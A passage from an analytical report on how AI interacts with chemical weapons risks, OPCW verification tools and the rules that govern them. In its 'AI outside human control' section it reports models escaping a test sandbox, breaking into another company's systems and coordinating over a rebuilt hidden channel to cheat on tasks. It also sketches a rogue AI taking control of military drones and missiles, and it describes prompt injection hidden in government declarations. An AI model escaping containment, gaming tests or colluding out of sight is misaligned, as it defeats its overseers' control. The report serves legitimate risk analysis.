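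Dependence between steps can also increase the risk, since a model that helps someone plan may help them again when production goes wrong. Controls may achieve less than the table suggests, because an attacker who can't get the materials for a chemical weapon may use a truck or a gun instead.

A stage with almost no chance of success keeps the expected number of successful attacks near zero. If the chance of getting materials were one in a thousand, the 1,000 attempts without AI would produce 0.018 successful attacks on average, and a twelvefold increase would raise that to only about 0.2.

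Some evidence from biology suggests that hands-on stages limit how much advice can help. The AISI trial found a large uplift for writing a virus-recovery protocol. But *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether the 153 participants in a laboratory trial completed a task with several stages. The two trials used different tasks, the laboratory trial could have missed a small effect, and its models are more than a year old.

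The probabilities in the table also depend on the attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's money, skills and materials to a ladder with missing rungs. Even after AI has filled every gap it can, a novice may still be far from able to carry out an attack.

### Which interactions have already happened?

The OPCW's advisers on AI name three security concerns: new toxic substances, cyber threats to chemical facilities and the malicious use of automated weapons (OPCW). Governments, researchers and campaigners have also raised concerns about war damage to industry, fabricated evidence and rivalry that weakens treaties.

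In the table below, "observed" means something has happened outside a test, "tested" means someone has tried it under controlled conditions, and "conjectured" means there is an argument for it but little or no direct evidence.

| Interaction | Without AI | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed systems carrying chemical weapons | Observed | Conjectured |
| Cyberattacks on chemical facilities | Observed | Hacking ability tested; one failed attempt observed at a water utility |
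| War damage to chemical industry | Observed | Conjectured |
| False claims about who used a weapon | Observed | Conjectured for forged evidence |
| Rivalry that weakens treaties | Observed | Conjectured |

Chemical and conventional risks already multiply each other, and the evidence that AI adds to this is much thinner.

### Drones that carry gas

In July 2025 Dutch military intelligence reported that Russian troops were dropping gas grenades from drones to force Ukrainian soldiers out of dugouts and trenches, where drones or artillery could then easily hit them (Kyiv Independent, reproduced in IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute's news digest). Used this way, gas makes conventional weapons deadlier even if it kills no one itself. Soldiers who die will probably be counted as victims of shelling or drone strikes, so the recorded death toll from chemical weapons may be too low.

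The Netherlands supports Ukraine, and the OPCW has not identified who used the riot control agent it found there. Still, the Dutch account is specific, and German intelligence contributed to it.

None of this requires AI, because a human pilot can drop a grenade from a drone. Guidance software could in future let one person control more drones. In March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the OPCW was first studying how drones could help with monitoring and emergencies (OPCW). It was also preparing a workshop with outside experts on drones, including their potential misuse by non-state groups. He cited no case of such a group using drones to deliver chemicals.

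### Cyberattacks on chemical plants

Chemical plants are a concern because they can hold toxic material in bulk. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city at night. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, though other estimates are several times higher. More than half a million people were injured. The toll was at least comparable to that of the attack on Halabja. The plant's owner blamed a saboteur, but most investigators blamed poor maintenance and safety equipment that wasn't working.

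In 2017 hackers used malware called Triton to attack the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such systems shut a plant down before a fault becomes an accident. The attack caused emergency shutdowns but no known toxic release. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributed the attack to a Russian research institute and warned that the group was still targeting the energy sector.

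The Triton attackers had no modern language models, but an intrusion in Mexico gives some idea of what these add. An unknown attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work, according to *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility (OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026)). According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the AI found an interface to an industrial system and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had not explicitly asked it to look for such systems. The attempts to get in through that interface failed.

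This is one failed attempt, and a skilled human might have noticed the same interface. But industrial equipment has been safer partly because few hackers understand it, and a model that recognises it without being asked weakens that protection. AI's hacking skills are also improving fast. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

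Cyberattacks have few physical stages, so better advice from AI leads to success more directly than it does in laboratory work. But an attack meant to cause a toxic release must also overcome physical obstacles, because industrial plants have mechanical safeguards and staff who can intervene.

The OPCW is itself a target of cyberattacks. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. Arias warned that a successful campaign of this kind could disable the OPCW's work or expose confidential information. He did not say whether the attackers had used AI.

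### Bombing chemical industry

Israel attacked four oil depots around Tehran on 7 March 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that the attacks could cause long-term harm to health, which Israeli forces did not appear to have considered. Iran's ambassador to the OPCW described dark, polluted rain in the city (Farajvand, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Hadi Farajvand*).

By the end of the month, the war had damaged or disrupted dozens of oil and gas sites across the region, and the bombing seemed to be spreading to other industry, according to *Iran War* (2026) by CEOBS, a British charity that monitors environmental damage in wars. CEOBS cautions that most of its reports came from social media and need more checking. Iran's internet blackout and delays in releasing satellite images also limited the information available. None of these accounts describes a release on the scale of Bhopal.

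An oil depot burns just as badly when a missile hits it precisely, so more accurate weapons do not solve this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that strikes on energy sites can spread pollution through shared air and water even if few civilians die in the attack itself. It also fears that such strikes will make attacks on desalination plants seem normal. Targeting software could make this damage more common by letting armies plan more strikes, though there is no good evidence that AI chose the depots in Tehran. The software could also help limit the damage if armies used it to estimate contamination before they attacked.

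Whether such attacks break the CWC is disputed. Farajvand called them a clear violation of its purpose, but also said that the treaty does not clearly prohibit attacks on chemical facilities intended to harm civilians. He argued that strikes near cities could do more damage than chemical weapons and asked for binding rules. Iran is a party to the war, but CISS, a Pakistani research centre, also sees a gap in the treaty, arguing that it depends too much on intent and overlooks the security of chemical plants in wartime.

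By contrast, FDD (2026) argues that Israel and the United States should keep striking facilities linked to chemical weapons. It notes that Israel bombed two petrochemical companies listed as concerns for weapons-related procurement, one by Britain and the other by Japan. Such a listing is a good reason to check exports, but it doesn't prove that a plant makes weapons. If a plant did hold chemicals for weapons, bombing it could release them and destroy the evidence inspectors would need.

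### Fabricated evidence

Governments obstructed chemical weapons investigations long before they could use AI. Russia protected Syria from accountability and tried to discredit the OPCW, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* predicts that future users of chemical weapons will start with riot control agents and escalate gradually, while spreading disinformation and impeding evidence collection.

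Cheap forgery makes genuine evidence less convincing. Take an investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance that an alleged attack happened and then sees a video of it. (These numbers are invented too.) If 80% of real attacks produce such a video and only 5% of false allegations do, the probability rises to

*0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%*

If AI makes forgery so easy that 40% of false allegations come with a video, a video raises the probability that an allegation is true to only 67%. A guilty government could then plausibly call even a genuine video a fake.

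SSPC, an Indian research group, claims in an opinion piece that AI-made videos, documents and testimony already cast doubt on verified attacks. But its examples from Syria and Ukraine are bots and content farms that amplified misleading stories, not forged evidence. The bots and content farms may well have done damage.

Chemical samples are harder to fake than images, especially when inspectors collect them and independent laboratories analyse them. Forged images therefore matter most when inspectors cannot reach the site and everyone must rely on videos and witnesses. But samples are not completely safe. The OPCW's advisers warn that someone could craft data to deceive AI-based detection systems, and this would be a bigger problem if inspectors came to depend on those systems.

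### Rivalry and the willingness to declare

In March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the world had been witnessing "the dismantling of the post-1945 international rules-based order" for years. Russia's shielding of Assad's government is one example. If governments can use chemical weapons without being punished, more of them may try, even if the technology doesn't change.

War can also make it riskier for states to be honest about their chemical facilities. In June 2025 Israel reportedly attacked a site in Karaj, Iran, right next to a chemical facility that Iran had declared and a laboratory that the OPCW had approved to analyse samples. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Sixty-Seventh Meeting* (2025), the OPCW knew of no harm to the laboratory's work. Iran later told the Council that the attack had disrupted the laboratory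 but released no toxic materials.

Sixty-six member states had already asked for and received information about the declared facility. The site Israel attacked was not a declared facility, and nothing in Arias's account suggests that a declaration guided the strike. But a government expecting war might now worry that its declarations could be used as a target list. Inspectors depend on those declarations.

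Competition over military AI could add to this mistrust. But the disputes over Syria, Ukraine and Iran are enough to explain most of the OPCW's political difficulties, so AI's contribution is conjecture.

### AI outside human control

Some people worry that an AI system could pursue a goal that conflicts with what its operators want, and that it would then benefit from being able to threaten or harm anyone who might stop it. Such a system would not have to invent a weapon, because many already exist. If they are right, existing weapons make a failure of AI safety more dangerous, even if no person intends harm.

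In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate and cheat when given tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. Other companies' models have since escaped from similar tests.

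These incidents show that a model with no hostile aim can break into a real company to get a better test score, and that a leading developer can see a warning and fail to act on it adequately.

They are much weaker evidence that a model would hurt people to reach a goal. The models were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they were supposed to do. The models attacked only software, and no weapon or industrial plant was involved.

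The main objection is that physical action still needs people and materials. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which AI helped design working viruses that infect bacteria. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, which makes it hard to argue that a rogue AI could soon manufacture a biological weapon. A chemical weapon would also need materials and a person or machine to handle them.

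An AI system could try to hire or deceive people into doing the physical work. But each helper might become suspicious and call the police, and each order for materials would leave the same records as an order from a human plotter. These obstacles will shrink if robots and remote laboratories improve, and a system that could run many schemes at once could keep going after more failures than a human group could.

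The objection is weaker for conventional weapons. Member states have destroyed their declared chemical stockpiles, so a runaway system would probably have to get someone to make a chemical weapon. But armies keep large numbers of finished missiles and drones, some of which depend on software and networks, and a system that gained control of those could use them without having to get any made. Outsiders can't easily judge how hard it would be to gain control, because safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified military networks. Loss of control therefore seems a stronger reason for keeping people in charge of weapons than for expecting a new chemical arsenal.

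### Do the risks compete for money?

Work on AI risks and work on chemical weapons inspection can compete for money within a single organisation. The AiXist Consortium (2025), which campaigns on existential risks from AI, told OPCW member states that the world could not fully anticipate AI-driven chemical threats without dedicated resources. The OPCW's advisers want it to hire data scientists and software engineers, but money spent on them can't be spent on inspectors, and late payments in 2025 had already forced the organisation to take €3 million from its working capital. The OPCW's shortage is due much more to unpaid dues than to spending on AI.

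Arnold and Mauroni complain that policymakers prepare for imagined attacks and neglect real ones, and their complaint applies to AI as well. Attention may be scarcer than money, so a government that focuses on runaway AI may have less attention for the gas grenades already falling in Ukraine.

But if AI raises the number of successful attacks, older controls also prevent more attacks. In the invented example at the start of this section, halving the chance of obtaining materials prevents 1.8 attacks without AI and 21.6 with it, twelve times as many.

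CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening. That is reasonable when the barrier is easy to restore, but halving an attacker's chance of success at any stage reduces the overall risk by the same amount, so it could be easier to strengthen a barrier that AI hasn't touched. If planning advice is already available everywhere, checking who buys certain materials may prevent more attacks than trying to make planning hard again.

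Some measures help against several of these risks. A plant that stores smaller amounts of toxic material, and keeps it further from homes, will do less harm in an accident, an air raid or a cyberattack. Emergency crews who can treat chemical casualties are useful whatever caused the release. The OPCW held 36 training and other capacity-building events for member states' experts between October 2025 and March 2026. A separate €8.2 million fund helps Ukraine with protection, including equipment and training for first responders.

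Better software security protects chemical plants and weapons from both human hackers and AI systems, and AI can help provide it. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. Strict limits on models that are good at hacking could therefore make some plants less safe, particularly if plant owners lose access to the models while attackers keep it.

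## Can AI make chemical weapons easier to detect and verify?

AI could save the OPCW's inspectors a lot of time and help them notice contradictions, but most of the tools for this are still proposals. In March 2026 the OPCW working group on AI made 16 recommendations, several about verification. The group wants experts to make the final decision wherever AI output could affect a judgement about a country.

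### Reading declarations

About 90 member states send the OPCW regular declarations about their chemical facilities and activities. They write in any of six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type in the data by hand, and many older documents exist only on paper.

The OPCW group proposes software that turns each document into text, translates it into English, and copies the important facts, such as which chemical a country imported and how much, into a database. Someone fluent in both languages would check the translation, because the same compound can have several names. An expert would then approve each record. The software must not correct anything, even what looks like a typing error, because it could be a discrepancy worth investigating.

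This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has begun developing similar tools. The group suggests that the OPCW start with a small pilot.

With the data in one place, the OPCW could more easily find inconsistencies, such as a country declaring that it exported more of a listed chemical than its trading partner says it received. Comparing the two numbers doesn't require AI, so AI helps here mostly by making them available. More advanced software could learn what a country's declarations normally look like and flag unusual ones, but the group recommends only that the OPCW look into this. An analyst would still have to decide whether a mismatch has an innocent explanation, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January.

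### Five violations in 10,000 records

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest records. The OPCW applies it to 10,000 records, of which 5 are violations. It gives

*0.95 × 5 ≈ 5 true alarms*

*0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200 false alarms*

so only about one alarm in 43 is real, even though the tool sounds very accurate. As with a filter that looks for attackers among chatbot users, the false alarms swamp the real ones because violations are so rare.

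The tool would still be useful. If inspectors picked 205 records at random, they would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any violation, whereas the 205 flagged records contain nearly all the violations. But visiting a site for every alarm would take about as many inspections as the OPCW carried out in the chemical industry in 2025, so analysts would have to check the alarms at their desks first. If they dismissed 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 10% of the real ones, a manageable 14 or so cases would remain, 4 of them real.

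A lower false alarm rate helps much more than a higher catch rate:

| Honest records wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 32% |

Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add, on average, a quarter of a violation.

False alarms are also a diplomatic problem, because each one flags a country or company that has done nothing wrong. If the OPCW treated alarms as accusations, honest governments would soon stop trusting it. A guilty government could also correctly point out that most alarms are false. An alarm should therefore lead first to a confidential request for clarification, and an inspector should decide whether the answer is good enough.

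The 95% figure would be hard to establish because few known violations are available to test a tool on. A tool that caught all five violations in a test could have a true catch rate as low as 48% (the bottom of a 95% confidence interval). Governments that cheat also try to make their declarations consistent, and a factory that a government leaves out of its declarations produces no record to flag.

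### Satellite images and open sources

For undeclared sites, the OPCW would need information from other sources. Software can compare satellite images taken on different dates to find new buildings or roads, or search large amounts of public data for signs of unusual purchases. The OPCW group's main example is a more modest use of satellite images, to assess the terrain around a site and how easily inspectors could reach it, which would make missions safer. That seems achievable soon, since inspectors can correct the assessment when they arrive.

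Finding a secret weapons plant is much harder. It may look like any other chemical plant in overhead images, and a small laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. An analyst would have to judge whether the images are recent and genuine, and whether there is enough evidence to question a government. Noticing a change is also useless if nobody acts on it, and nobody acted on the American analyst's record of changes at the Minab school.

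### Identifying a chemical from instrument readings

Chemists identify an unknown substance partly by the pattern it produces in an instrument. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Software then looks for the same pattern in a library of known substances. Because these libraries cover only a fraction of the molecules that exist, a new or unusual substance may have no match.

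AI can extend the library by predicting the patterns of molecules that nobody has measured. It can also suggest which structures could have produced a given pattern. The OPCW group reports that, for one common technique, predictions are nearly as accurate as measurements for many classes of compound. But samples from the site of a suspected attack are often mixtures of breakdown products, pollution and unknown substances, which makes them much harder to analyse than a pure compound.

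A larger library also makes coincidental matches more likely. To use invented numbers, suppose each wrong entry has a one in 100,000 chance of matching a sample. A library of 10,000 entries would then give a false match for about one sample in ten, while a library of 10 million would give about 100 false matches for every sample. Chemists would have to rule these out with other tests. A match with a predicted pattern is a good lead, but before the OPCW announces that someone used a chemical weapon, a laboratory should confirm the result against a real reference sample if it can. The group wants the OPCW's partner laboratories to help validate any such software.

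### Combining sensors

Two detectors that measure different properties of a substance are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless samples and detects 90% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Dangerous samples caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 90% |
| Alarm if both react | 0.25% | 81% |
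| Alarm if either reacts | 9.75% | 99% |

An inspector deciding whether to put on a mask should use the last rule, because a missed agent could be fatal, while someone deciding whether to accuse a country should want both detectors to agree. People still have to decide which error is worse, although software can calculate these rates.

Two detectors' errors are not fully independent, because conditions such as humid weather can affect both. The OPCW group describes systems that learn to weight each sensor's readings according to the conditions. An EU research project has combined readings from fixed and mobile sensors to estimate the level of threat. A system that combined gas sensors with heat images identified types of fire without error in tests, but fires are much easier to stage for testing than chemical attacks. The group wants the OPCW to validate such systems before relying on them,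 including drone-mounted sensors that could check a site before anyone enters.

### Training inspectors

Training tools are the most mature of these applications, and several are already on sale. A trainee wearing a headset can practise inspecting a large factory or a store of old weapons without danger. An Italian military school uses an EU-funded system that trains people to deal with chemical and other hazards.

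The University of Vienna and a non-profit organisation have added simulated witnesses who react to how a trainee speaks and may give wrong answers if the trainee is aggressive. This could be valuable, because interviews with people who worked on Assad's weapons have been an important part of the OPCW's work in Syria.

Virtual training can't reproduce the heat and weight of protective equipment or the fear of a real mission, and trainees may become overconfident or treat the exercises as a game. The OPCW group therefore wants instructors to supervise them and wants inspectors to keep training with real chemical agents.

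### The Research Challenge and the workshops in China

The OPCW launched an AI Research Challenge in July 2024 to find out what AI could do for its work (OPCW (2024)). It selected four projects. The Dutch research organisation TNO worked on automatically identifying listed chemicals and tracing their origins (*Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025)). A British defence laboratory looked for chemical signatures that would help investigators compare samples (*Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025)). South Korea's military academy gathered data to improve detection and make field missions safer (*Building a big data repository* (2025)). The fourth project, at the University of Alberta in Canada, was to produce a reference library of known and unknown threats.

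The teams were due to submit their final reports by the end of 2025. The OPCW group's March 2026 report still refers to the results in the future tense and gives no accuracy figures for any of the projects. The challenge is therefore good evidence of what the OPCW wants, but it does not yet show whether any of the projects work.

The OPCW has also held training for member states. In June 2025, 39 people from 28 countries attended a four-day workshop in Shanghai, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). One expert presented sensor-equipped robots that patrol industrial sites 24 hours a day. Participants recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its work, and the organisation decided to run an AI training programme every year.

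A second workshop, in Hangzhou in September 2026, drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries and included tabletop exercises, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Both workshops were mainly for teaching and discussion. They may have helped officials make better informed decisions about buying these tools, but they provide little evidence about how well the tools work for detection.

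### Threats that nobody has seen yet

The OPCW group also suggests using AI to anticipate chemical threats that nobody has encountered yet. Otherwise, the OPCW may learn about a new agent only after it has harmed people. If it knew roughly what to expect, it could prepare detectors and protective equipment. The University of Alberta already has a project along these lines, *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025).

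A study of possible threats could help someone who wants to create one. The drug-discovery company whose software proposed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022 also meant only to warn people. An OPCW study would probably be more reliable, and therefore more dangerous if it leaked. Hackers already target the OPCW, and its members include governments it suspects of hiding weapons.

The objection is stronger against research into how someone could make a new weapon than against research into how to detect one or protect people from it. The OPCW could study detection and protection without doing much research into making weapons. Before it produces any results, it should also decide who may see them, because it cannot take back a leaked file. For some questions, not doing the study may be the safest choice.

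### Would AI have found Syria's hidden weapons?

AI probably can't make chemical weapons easier to detect and verify unless inspectors can get into the suspected sites. The OPCW's experts found contradictions in Assad's declaration using ordinary methods. Better software might have found them sooner or ranked the suspected sites more accurately, but it could not have tested what was in a buried barrel, and Assad would still have decided where inspectors could go.

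No government requested a challenge inspection, even when the United States was sure enough of Assad's guilt to launch air strikes. A lack of evidence was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although a stronger analysis might have persuaded a government to ask for an inspection.

Software could not have brought about Syria's change of attitude towards destroying the old regime's chemical weapons. When the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, it cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In November its director-general praised Syria's cooperation in destroying the weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

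AI could be much more useful now that inspectors have access. At five minutes a page, one person would need almost three years to read the more than 57,000 pages that Syrian authorities have handed over. Software could translate and sort them far faster and find names or places that appear in several files, so that inspectors know where to go first. Faster analysis would not have saved the cylinders that vanished near Aleppo, though, because the OPCW already knew where they were.

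### Confidential data and unequal states

Declarations can contain trade secrets and sensitive information about a country's defences. The OPCW keeps this data on computers with no connection to outside networks, and the OPCW group wants any AI that processes it to run in the same isolated environment or in a highly secure private cloud. Otherwise, an outside company's model might store confidential information and later reveal it. Under this rule, the OPCW can't simply use the best models that companies offer over the internet.

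The group warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it reads. Isolation does not prevent this, and it is a particular problem for an inspectorate because the documents come from the governments it is checking. A dishonest government could, for example, hide an instruction to ignore a discrepancy. Keeping the original document and having a person check the extracted data would make this harder.

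The group also wants member states to be fully informed about how the OPCW uses AI. That would help honest governments trust the system, but a government that knew exactly what triggers an alarm could avoid triggering it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the safeguards and error rates but keep the detailed rules for triggering alarms secret.

Member states differ greatly in what they can do with AI. Some have advanced systems, while others lack experts or adequate rules for protecting data. Countries that submit handwritten or poorly scanned declarations could get more false alarms because software misreads their documents more often. The OPCW should therefore measure error rates separately for each format and language.

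The OPCW group proposes narrowing the gap by pairing states that have advanced AI with states that don't. The OPCW has run a similar scheme for chemical laboratories since 2002. Xinhua reported that a Chinese vice minister at the Hangzhou workshop offered to develop more AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help developing countries. Such help could be valuable, but governments that already accuse the OPCW of bias would probably distrust a detection tool supplied by a rival. Independent testing would make such a tool easier for them to accept.

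### The missing tests

*Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that no public test measures whether AI can help an analyst find a chemical weapons programme. A model could do well on the existing tests of chemical knowledge and refusals and still fail to notice a suspicious pattern in customs records.

The essay proposes testing models on realistic fragments of public information, some from documented weapons cases and some from similar but innocent activity. Testers would measure how many real cases a model finds, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether its stated confidence is justified. The test would need no information about how to make a weapon.

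A test of whether AI models can detect chemical weapons use would be difficult to build, because there are few confirmed cases and governments dispute many of them. The models' training data probably also includes the famous cases, so a model might recognise the Syrian ones without detecting anything from the evidence. The essay expresses only low to moderate confidence that such a test would improve detection.

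The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common violations are among the cases checked. If half the test cases were real violations, 98% of the alarms from the tool in the earlier example would be correct, compared with about 2% when it is applied to the 10,000 records. An inspector could therefore learn little from a published score unless it came with the false alarm rate and an estimate of how rare violations are.

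## Which rules and safeguards apply, and where do they fail to reach?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) already bans any chemical weapon designed with AI, but no international body oversees the software that might help design it. Governments have only just agreed to start drafting rules on the most autonomous conventional weapons. Other measures apply to particular stages of a weapons effort, and each has limits.

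| Measure | Stage it acts on | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| The CWC's ban | Intent, and later stages if police find out | Governments that expect no punishment |
| Safeguards on AI models | Planning, some of production | Open-weight models |
| Checks by chemistry software companies | Planning | Software on the user's own computer |
| Checks by cloud laboratories | Production | Private laboratories |
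| Controls on chemicals | Materials | States that make their own |
| Rules on autonomous weapons (not yet drafted) | Delivery | Software that only recommends targets |

### A weapon designed with AI is already illegal

Article I of the CWC forbids member states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Under the general purpose criterion, the ban applies whether or not the chemical is listed in the treaty's schedules, and whether a chemist or a program designed it. A government that used software to search for a new nerve agent in order to arm itself would very likely be in breach before it had made any. The drug-discovery company whose software generated 40,000 toxic molecules did not breach the treaty, because it wanted to warn people and made none of them.

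The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, so Article VII requires each member to criminalize the acts it bans, both for everyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. This lets police arrest someone who is still planning an attack if they can prove intent, and chat logs could help them do so. But in the early 2020s dozens of members still lacked laws covering everything the treaty requires, and a few states, including Egypt and North Korea, had never joined.

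The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to forbid their companies from helping anyone make chemical weapons. That ban would plainly cover an AI company that knowingly supplied a model for this purpose. It probably wouldn't cover a company whose chatbot broke the company's rules by giving a stranger dangerous advice, because criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent.

The ban on chemical weapons depends on what a chemical is for, so it hardly burdens honest chemists. But it relies heavily on fear of punishment, which did not stop Assad, who had Russia's protection, or Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader expected a world war.

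### The OPCW's mandate and its lists

The OPCW's working group on AI acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The OPCW can't license a model or order a software company to check its customers. The group thinks the OPCW could still contribute to certification standards for AI in chemistry and take part in international talks on AI rules when they cover chemical weapons.

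The group also wants the OPCW to list warning signs that would help national authorities recognise misuse, such as an unusual pattern of requests to a synthesis-planning service. Government experts would help write the list and keep it up to date. Most of these signs would appear in private companies' records, so the list will be useful only if companies look for the signs and know whom to tell.

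The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules determine which chemicals states must declare in most detail, and much of routine inspection follows from them. Changing the schedules requires governments to agree, and no such process could keep up with software that proposes thousands of molecules in an afternoon. Member states first changed them in November 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, to add Novichok agents. The change came into force in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning in Salisbury.

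The OPCW should not try to list every molecule predicted to be toxic. Many would turn out to be less toxic than predicted or impossible to make, and publishing a list would reveal which ones the experts feared. The ban already covers unlisted weapons, so delays in listing mainly reduce early warning, because inspectors get less information about unlisted chemicals.

### Safeguards on general-purpose models

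Developers of general-purpose models use four main kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Vetted access limits the most sensitive abilities to organisations the developer has approved. Monitoring tracks how people use their accounts over time, so that the developer can close an account or call the police.

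Refusals, filters, vetted access and monitoring apply mainly to planning and to the part of production where an attacker needs advice. Refusals and filters sometimes turn away a student or a factory safety officer who has a good reason to ask about a poison. Vetted access avoids this for approved researchers, but people at small or little-known institutions may find it hard to get approval. Monitoring reduces users' privacy.

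It is unclear whether these safeguards cover chemistry as fully as biology. Anthropic's and OpenAI's danger thresholds each cover both chemical and biological weapons, so a model that crosses a threshold should in principle get safeguards for both. But nearly all the automated tests used for the ratings are about biology, as were the abilities that Anthropic restricted in Mythos 5.1.

AI developers may have a good reason to filter chemistry requests less strictly than virology requests. Very few people need help with dangerous viruses, but millions work with toxic industrial chemicals, so an equally strict filter for chemistry would probably block much more legitimate work. Developers could settle whether the difference is justified by publishing how often their safeguards block dangerous requests and harmless ones in each field. Those figures would not reveal how the safeguards work.

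The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the strongest safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Safeguards that a skilled tester can defeat after long effort may still stop novices, who could learn the most from a chatbot's advice.

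### Models that anyone can download

Many safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't watch how people use it or close their accounts, and users can remove some of the protections.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates, using outside data on models up to October 2025, that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk. If the gap held, open-weight models of similar general ability appeared roughly between November 2025 and March 2026, and people have been able to download them for at least nine months.

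This suggests that safeguards on a proprietary model provide only months of protection. Governments could use that time to strengthen controls at other stages. Those models may not be able to help someone make a chemical weapon, though. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its own model could, and general ability is only a rough guide to skill in chemistry.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, a safeguard that remains after the model is released. This is difficult in chemistry because the knowledge needed to make a weapon overlaps heavily with what ordinary chemists need to know.

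Banning capable open-weight models would seriously hinder research. Universities use them because they are cheap and because other scientists can repeat the work on exactly the same model. Companies and hospitals can run them without sending confidential data to anyone. The OPCW might need one too, since its advisers want any AI that reads declarations to run in an isolated or highly secure environment. A ban in one country would also do little about models released elsewhere.

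A more modest rule would require developers to test a model for dangerous chemical abilities before they release its weights. The test matters more for open-weight models than for others, because the developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied its weights.

### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine. One is that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more damaging, but conventional attacks are not among the four.

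The code treats those four kinds of weapon as a single risk, so a company might be able to satisfy it with tests mostly about biology. The Act also excludes military AI and software developed solely for scientific research, so it does not regulate targeting systems such as Maven and probably does not cover some specialised chemistry tools.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. These include the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The Tokyo subway attack, with 12 deaths and 54 severe injuries by one count, would just exceed that threshold, but most recorded chemical terrorist attacks would fall well below it. The law works mainly by letting outsiders compare what a company does with its published promises.

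Congress has passed no comparable federal law. A bipartisan group of House members proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of rules that differ by state.

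The FRONTIER Act has changed since then and is now one of three major proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

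Approval before release would be the strongest of these measures at the planning stage, because the government could stop a model before anyone used it. It would also delay useful models for chemists and drug developers. Its effect on chemical risk would depend on whether the government's evaluators tested chemistry properly, and they have few published tests to use.

### Chemistry software and remote laboratories

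General-purpose models get most of the attention from lawmakers, but people who want to plan a synthesis can also use specialised software. Some companies offer it with little or no check on who the user is. The OPCW group sets out three possible safeguards for these companies:

- checking customers' identity, and sometimes their employer and purpose, before giving them advanced features
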